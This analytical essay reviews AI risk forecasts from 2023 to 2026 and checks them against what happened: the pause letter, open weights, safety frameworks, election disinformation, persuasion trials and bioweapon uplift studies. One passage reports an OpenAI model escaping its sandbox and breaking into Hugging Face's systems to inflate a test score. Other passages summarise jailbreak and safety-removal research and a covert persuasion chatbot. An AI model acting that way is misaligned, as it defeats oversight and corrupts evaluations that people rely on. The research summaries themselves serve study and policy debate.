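The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers.

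"Pause Giant AI Experiments" said that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. It asked whether society should let machines fill its information channels with propaganda, take over all jobs, or become minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It said that unelected company leaders should not make such decisions for everyone, and that developers were racing to build systems they could not understand or reliably control. It concluded that nobody should build a powerful system until there was good reason to think its risks were manageable.

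The letter called for a public, verifiable pause binding on all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Developers could continue working on existing systems.

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and its four listed authors, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought it directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harm that companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to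 disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The organisers replied in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people could care about both kinds of harm. That is true, but it does not fully answer the criticism, because the pause would have applied only to models stronger than GPT-4 and left every product already on sale untouched. The letter also called for laws, including liability for harm, that came closer to what Gebru and colleagues wanted, but the headlines were about the pause.

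Other critics said that nobody could enforce the pause. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote on Twitter that only governments could make companies stop, and that having governments halt technologies they did not understand would be "awful innovation policy" (Fortune, 2023). The investor Daniel Petre saw no chance that China or Russia would stop (Fortune, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, 2023). Mitchell pointed out that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

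The organisers reasonably answered Mitchell by proposing to set the limit by the amount of computation used in training. Ng's first point did not contradict the letter, which included a request for governments to step in. On foreign rivals, the organisers argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. But they conceded that the new rules and institutions they wanted would take longer than that. A pause long enough to build those institutions would also have given competitors more time, so the organisers' argument about rivals holds only for a pause too short to achieve its purpose.

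### What followed the letter

No company announced a pause, and Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) described the supposed pause as having been "more like a firing gun". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one (Mollman, 2023). In May Google said it was training a new model, Gemini, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. In September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

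However, nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in those six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training a successor. Public releases therefore look a little like a pause, but there was no agreement, verification or shared set of safety rules. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian in September that he had never expected companies to stop. He said many of their leaders privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone".

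The letter probably had more effect on politics. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. In May, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, and Britain called a summit on AI safety for November. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had lost its organisers credibility with developers, whose cooperation they needed.

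The letter posed its fears as questions without dates, so by 2026 there was no deadline to check them against. The evidence is strongest for its description of a race. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, among them Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI that speeds up its own development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that they were asking for the option to slow down later, not for a pause now. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies "could just stop". The economist Christian Catalini objected, as Petre had three years earlier, that China would not wait.

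There is also some evidence that developers cannot reliably control their systems. Days before the 2026 letter, according to The Next Web, an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to raise its score on an internal test. GPT-4 was far from able to do anything like that. Still, the incident involved only two companies and fell far short of the loss of control over civilisation that the letter described.

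The evidence so far counts against a more literal reading of the letter, that training anything beyond GPT-4 was too dangerous. Companies have built many far stronger models since, and none has caused a catastrophe. Mass unemployment has not arrived either, although economists disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find work. Machine-written text did spread widely, but that doesn't show whether propaganda of this kind changed anyone's mind.

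### The leak of LLaMA

Three weeks before GPT-4 appeared, Meta announced LLaMA, a group of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 on most tests, although it was less than a tenth of the size. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case.

VentureBeat reports that LeCun, asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get LLaMA, blamed the reaction to Galactica, which people had told Meta "was going to destroy the fabric of society". His answer suggests that Meta restricted LLaMA at least partly to avoid another scandal. If so, it had less reason to ask whether the restriction would stop a determined person. Every approved applicant received a complete copy of the weights and could pass it on. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the anonymous forum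 4chan.

Programmers adapted the models quickly. By mid-March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian developer, had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 training the smallest version to follow instructions. The team called its model Alpaca and put a demonstration online, but soon took it down, citing the cost and the model's tendency to produce false statements.

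On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to warn that people could misuse LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, invasions of privacy and harassment. They said that ChatGPT had refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money, while LLaMA had complied. They thought Meta should have foreseen that the weights would spread, and asked how it had assessed the risks before releasing the model.

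The example shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but not that it gave a fraudster much help, since anyone who can write to a parent can write such a note. The model would be more useful to a gang that wanted thousands of notes in several languages. Tegmark feared greater harm, and in September he compared sharing powerful models to handing out blueprints for biological weapons, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* (2023).

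### The case for open weights

Zuckerberg responded to the critics by releasing LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, that July, free for most commercial uses. He argued that openness makes software safer because more people can find and fix problems. Meta had also said that restricting access to such models kept researchers from understanding them and reducing their bias.

Within days of the leak, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted the predicted harm in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023). They argued, much as Benkler had about GPT-2, that disinformation was already cheap to produce and that propagandists struggled mainly to get people to see and believe it. The argument is persuasive for propaganda but does not cover fraud by private message, because the criminal sends the message directly to a chosen victim.

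Research soon supported part of Meta's argument. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used models built on LLaMA to find strings of characters that made a chatbot ignore its safety training. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models. The researchers needed the weights to find this weakness. Companies could then work on fixing it, but attackers could also use the method.

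Other experiments showed that safety training gives a model little protection once its weights are public. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The senators had complained that LLaMA lacked ChatGPT's refusals, but refusals in an open model mainly stop people who will neither pay that much to remove them nor look for a copy that someone else has already altered.

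In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported to the president on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence to show that restrictions were needed, or to rule them out for good. The agency considered marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended, and took seriously how little anyone had measured. It advised the government to watch for particular dangers and be ready to act if they appeared, but monitoring cannot reverse a release.

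### What open models have done since

Criminals and governments have used open models. In July 2023 a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails. It was reportedly based on EleutherAI's GPT-J, which had been public since 2021, so this product at least did not depend on the leak. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a LLaMA model for intelligence work, which Meta's licence prohibited. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future found that CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network, was running altered Llama 3 models on its own servers instead of using American companies' services. Meta therefore could not cut off the network by closing its account, as OpenAI could have done if CopyCop had used its service.

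These cases confirm that misuse occurred, and CopyCop shows that open weights give a propagandist a real advantage, but they give little indication of how much misuse there was. Nobody has published a count of frauds committed with LLaMA, and a victim usually cannot tell which model wrote a message. The senators were right about several kinds of misuse, but there is no good evidence that the leak itself caused a large increase in any of them.

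OpenAI measured the danger differently in August 2025, when it published the weights of a large model for the first time since GPT-2. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company described the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed that a skilled attacker would retrain the model, gpt-oss, for harm, so they retrained it themselves and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly more capable than other open models in biology and no more capable in hacking.

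This was a much better test than asking a model whether it would write a fraudulent note, because it took into account what people can do to a model after its release. But future attackers may have better methods than OpenAI's researchers had, and the baseline in the comparison with existing open models rises, a weakness that Bengio and colleagues described.

By late 2026 open models were close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by about three months on general tests. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. A company that now keeps a dangerous ability behind an API may therefore have only months before somebody publishes an open model with a similar ability.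 That can be long enough to repair software but is too short to change the habits that fraudsters exploit.

### The first safety frameworks

OpenAI had tested GPT-4 without first saying what results would stop its release. In September 2023 ARC's testing team, which later became the separate organisation METR, proposed that developers write down such conditions beforehand. A developer would state which dangerous abilities its current safeguards could handle, test its models for them regularly, and pause if a model exceeded what the safeguards could handle before better ones were ready. Because the pause would depend on test results rather than a date, the team hoped to win support both from people who wanted a moratorium and from people who thought one premature.

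Anthropic published the first such policy that month. It set stricter rules for more dangerous models, using a scale based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Other companies followed with their own policies, and most set their first thresholds for help with biological weapons and for hacking.

| Date | Company and policy | What the first version promised |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Pause training if safeguards for the next danger level are not ready |
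| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Test for "critical capability levels" and prepare a response before a model reaches one |
| February 2025 | Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Withhold models with "high" risk and stop developing those with "critical" risk |

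In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish policies of this kind. The policies let people check a company's decision against what it had said earlier, which nobody could do with GPT-2 or GPT-4. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran most of the tests and could rewrite its policy. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their policies and follow them, but the law lets the companies decide how much danger is acceptable.

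## Elections and persuasion: the forecast flood of machine-made propaganda

By 2022 there was still little sign of the machine-made propaganda that OpenAI had feared since GPT-2. ChatGPT revived the fear, because anyone could now produce fluent text for free, and India, the United States and the European Union were all due to vote in 2024.

### What the forecasters expected

The most detailed forecast was *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which researchers at OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown published in January 2023 after a workshop with 30 experts. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to sway an audience's opinions. The researchers thought cheap machine-written text could attract more propagandists and give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda. Campaigns would be easier to expand, and new tactics might appear, such as chatbots that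 talk to people one at a time. Messages might become more convincing, especially when the propagandist did not know the target's language or culture well. They might also be harder to detect, because investigators often identify a campaign by its repeated text, and a model can word every post differently.

The researchers were highly confident only that language models would be useful to propagandists. They gave no dates and did not estimate how many people the propaganda would persuade. They also pointed out that a propagandist still has to distribute the text and find readers who believe it.

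A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. The Forum linked this risk to AI and to the coming elections. The ranking came from a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policy-makers and business leaders. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, respondents rated how severe each risk would be. The survey is therefore good evidence of what worried respondents, but it contained no prediction of a specific event that could later be checked.

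OpenAI's Sam Altman made a narrower claim on Twitter in October 2023. He expected AI to surpass people at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. An experiment can test whether a model persuades better than people do, but damage to elections is much harder to establish, and a model could be extremely persuasive without causing any.

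### The argument that demand limits misinformation

Some researchers disagreed before the elections. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier answered the common fears that AI would produce more misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader.

They argued that a larger quantity of false stories would spread only if people wanted more than they could already find. Misinformation was already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw very little of it. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of it. These users already had plenty, other people were not looking for it, and attention is limited, so most of the additional material would go unread.

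On quality, they pointed out that propagandists could already make more polished fakes with Photoshop and often did not bother. Most people got their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI could also help honest journalists. Because reliable news is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to outweigh it.

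They answered that tailoring a message does not make it cheaper to reach a reader. Language models also had no direct information about individual users, and earlier experiments with personalised political advertising had found small effects that depended heavily on context.

The argument about quantity is the strongest because it holds however good the models become, whereas the argument about tailoring depended partly on what models could do in 2023. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies. In a footnote, they also set aside as entirely speculative the idea that chatbots might befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation.

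### What researchers counted in 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had doubted the predicted wave of disinformation when LLaMA leaked. They checked that view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which examined every case in *Wired*'s database of AI use in the year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

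For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making a similar fake without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. The best-known fake was a January 2024 robocall that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reported that a street magician had made it in 20 minutes for $1, though a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

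This comparison works for single recordings but not for large volumes of text. A propagandist might afford a few hundred dollars for one video but not for each of 100,000 comments, and OpenAI had worried about text at that scale. *Wired* could hardly have included such text in its database, because nobody can reliably recognise a short machine-written comment. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the database might have many gaps, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, covering a longer period, had only 133 entries. They also cited the News Literacy Project, which counted seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI-made items in the American campaign.

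The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, confirmed 16 viral fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET, an engineering institution. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quoted the institute's finding that the American campaign had "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes.

Samuel Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told Parliament in January 2025 that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI-made disinformation had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Politicians and influencers had spread far more falsehoods without AI, and the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them. Both findings fit the argument about demand. But a count of viral cases omits private messages and posts that each reach only a few readers.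 The institute also did not compare the votes of people who had seen the fakes with those of similar people who had not, so it could have missed an effect of a percentage point or less.

Stockwell also described harms that would not show up in election results. Pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians distressed their targets and might discourage other women from standing. One candidate received online abuse after users wrongly decided that he did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited. Stockwell partly blamed exaggerated warnings about AI for such conspiracy theories.

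Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. This figure covers many more posts than the databases do, but fact-checkers examine only a small, unrepresentative share of posts. They also judge whether a claim is false, and usually cannot tell whether a machine wrote it.

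OpenAI could better tell who wrote the text because it could see its customers' requests. In May 2024 it reported stopping five covert influence operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and found no sign that its models had meaningfully enlarged their audiences. By October it had disrupted more than 20 hacking and influence operations that year. However, a group that ran an open model on its own servers, as the Russian network CopyCop later did, would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

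Each of these methods can miss something, but they mostly miss different things, so a flood large enough to change several national elections would probably have shown up in at least one of them. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), a study for the Munich Security Conference, likewise found AI disinformation "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected".

There is less agreement about the reason. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the idea that quality, cost and distribution are the main limits on deepfakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and others kept their use of AI obvious, or used it for promotion, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If fear of those penalties is the main restraint, deceptive use could increase quickly wherever they weaken, even if public demand for misinformation stays the same.

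### The elections of 2025 and the American midterms of 2026

Misuse continued in 2025. The Alan Turing Institute described financial scams built around elections, attempts to keep people from voting, and fakes that were harder to debunk. It also reported "data-poisoning" attacks, in which people plant false material for chatbots to pick up. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, which Catherine Connolly won with 63% of the vote, a fake news bulletin showed her withdrawing from the race.

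In the American midterms of November 2026, a lot of AI content came from the campaigns themselves. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that the sum was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The ratio is so large mainly because so little was spent in 2024, at most about $62,000. But $187 million is still a large sum, and campaigns spent it on getting people to see ads that AI had made cheap to produce.

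The ads don't seem to have achieved much. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans suffered heavy losses and that James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows how either party would have done without the ads. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and less trust, which election results don't measure.

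One foreign operation reached readers through existing news outlets, so it did not need to build its own audience. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories. The operatives offered the stories to small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published it. It is not known whether the stories changed any reader's mind.

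In January 2023, the researchers had therefore foreseen much of what propagandists would do. As they predicted, the range of users widened, and Stockwell lists politicians, influencers and ordinary voters alongside foreign states. A commercial firm in Israel ran one of the five operations that OpenAI stopped in May 2024. The Iranian stories got past editors, which is consistent with the researchers' warning that detection would become harder. But in the two years covered by the World Economic Forum's ranking, researchers could not attribute any national election result to AI-made disinformation. The misuse occurred roughly when people expected it, but on a smaller scale and with much less visible effect than the public warnings had implied.

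The same warning appeared before each election. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", then described the danger to the midterms.

### AI against champion debaters

Altman's prediction about persuasion was more accurate. GPT-3's propaganda had been about as convincing as propaganda written by people, but later models could also hold a conversation and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested such models against skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to win.

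In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Participants were not told which it was. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

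| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 to 14 points |

Forty-three of the debaters received coaching in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

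The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The kinds of persuader that made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when a partner gave them false information.

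The researchers also tested whether people would act on what they heard. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

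For text conversations, Altman was right that AI would become better at persuasion than skilled people. Without an agreed test for superhuman general intelligence, no one can say whether this came "well before" it. The experiments also don't show how AI would compare with a good speaker in the same room, or with a friend whose advice the listener already trusts.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

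Participants in these experiments were paid to sit through an argument that lasted a median of 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) asked what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to influence people during ordinary use.

The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, they randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had a normal chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation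 in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers converted the results into votes by counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" in an imaginary referendum. The hidden campaign moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. These figures are shares of people changing sides, so they are not directly comparable with the average shifts in the debating experiments. On a finer scale built from three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) for the hidden campaign and 0.36 for the open conversation.

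Part of this tenfold difference arose because many participants never encountered the subject. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday talk about work and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the group had encountered basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never encountered basic income.

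But lack of opportunity explains only a small part of the gap. The estimated effect on people who did hear the argument was 0.068, about double the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also weaker, typically 54 words on basic income compared with 212 in the open chat. Their effect may also have faded before it was measured, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. But even among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect was less than a third of the open conversation's. People with more openings were no more persuaded than those with fewer.

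Users in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or bring up politics more often, but users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice.

### What this means for the original fear

The fear of a persuasive machine assumed both that AI could change minds and that it would get the chance to do so with millions of people. The first assumption now has strong support. Simon, Altay and Mercier were right to doubt the second, at least for material that people come across in passing. But their general view that persuasion is difficult does not fit the newer results well. In the debating experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI.

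The results of Velez and colleagues are only partly reassuring. A shift of 1 point could decide a close election. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade. But they chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, and they expected smaller effects on more divisive subjects.

Their experiment also provides little evidence about persuaders who start the conversation themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. This resembles the tactic that the January 2023 forecasters called one-on-one chatbots and that Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative. Such a campaign can bring up politics without waiting for the voter to do so, but it has to get a stranger to keep replying, and there is no good public evidence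 on how often it succeeds.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to track four dangers: persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, by a narrow margin, and "low" for the other three, so the framework permitted the model's release.

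In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to deal with influence operations through its rules for users, and it supported technical standards and state laws for labelling the origin of content.

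In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He thought OpenAI was treating persuasion as an ordinary and reversible problem, and he did not expect it to stay that way as models improved. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its other policies, instead of as a core risk. Altman himself said in October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover.

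OpenAI's decision is consistent with its definition of severe harm, since no known influence operation has come near those numbers. But the definition excludes even serious damage to an election unless it leads to deaths or enormous losses. Removing the category also ended a commitment to test each new model's persuasiveness, about a year before Hackenburg and colleagues showed that existing models could beat expert persuaders.

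Researchers would now need to combine laboratory tests with figures on how often people discuss politics with a chatbot, which mostly only the companies can collect. Anthropic published some of these figures before the midterms, and Velez and colleagues cite them. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

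## Biological weapons: from classroom demonstrations to controlled trials

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers but kept biological weapons, because an epidemic could easily cause the thousands of deaths in the company's definition of severe harm. The fear is that a language model could help people with no training in biology carry out an attack that previously only experts could attempt. Researchers can't test this by counting attacks, because there are hardly any. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 of them involved a biological weapon, and more than half of those killed nobody. The evidence comes from exercises and trials, which became much more careful between 2023 and 2026.

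### The warnings of 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without a scientific background had one hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help them plan a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, explained in general terms how scientists make viruses, and pointed to published instructions. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online, while the third presented its questions as concern about laboratory accidents and met no refusals.

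Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic viruses "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". But they also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic. They thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, because non-scientists could not make the one that would certainly spread, and the other three might not spread well enough. They described their work as a classroom exercise without detailed records. They recommended that outside experts test large models before release and that developers leave the most dangerous biology papers out of the training data. They also recommended that every company that makes DNA to order screen its customers' requests, which would be useful even if chatbots added nothing to the danger.

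The following month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that the company had studied the question for six months with biosecurity experts (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that existing models could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from recent progress, he saw a substantial risk that, without suitable safeguards, models would be able to supply the rest within two to three years. Reuters reported that senators from both parties expressed alarm (*US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, 2023).

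This forecast is easier to check than most early warnings because it has a date and a condition. It concerned what models would be able to do between July 2025 and July 2026, not whether anyone would carry out an attack. Its weakness was the evidence, which Anthropic described only in general terms in public and offered to explain to senators in private.

Neither warning included a public comparison with people who had no model. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, pointed out that the MIT exercise could not show whether chatbots gave the students anything they would not have found with a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had called this an open question, but suggested that chatbots might be better because a search engine answers the question a user types, while a chatbot can also mention a problem the user did not know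 to ask about.

Peppin and colleagues also argued that getting information is only an early step toward an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skills, and must then produce the agent and release it. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

Both sides can cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose biological weapons failed even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. One theory is that he misunderstood the organism he was working with, in which case a chatbot might have corrected him. But if an organised group with a virologist failed, an untrained person working alone would probably need much more help than a single correction.

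### Two comparisons in January 2024

Mouton and colleagues, at the research institute RAND, added the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. They set up twelve teams of three, usually with a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models. Three teams played attackers in each of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. One of the three teams had only the internet, and the other two each had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023 as well. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan of attack.

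Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers multiplied the biology score by the security score and took the square root, so a plan needed both scores to be high to rate well overall. One team scored 4.50 for security but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

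Plans averaged 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one, and none reached a satisfactory level. Most teams using one particular model complained that it refused too many questions, so they went back to ordinary searches. The people on a team seemed to matter more than the model. Two extra teams that knew little about biology or language models received the lowest and third-lowest scores, although both had a model. A third extra team, made up of experts in getting around safeguards, received the highest score, mainly because it read scientific papers carefully, though fewer experts had scored its plan.

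OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each person had up to five hours to write answers to five tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

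GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists may have gained more because they asked better questions, but they also had a more helpful version of GPT-4 than the students did, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

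OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. Because biological attacks were still rare, they concluded that the main obstacle was more likely to be a lack of laboratory access or expertise than a lack of information, which supports the second objection to the 2023 warnings. Walsh (2024) added that even "mild uplift" might overstate the result, because the participants had only gathered information.

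### How a study can miss a real effect

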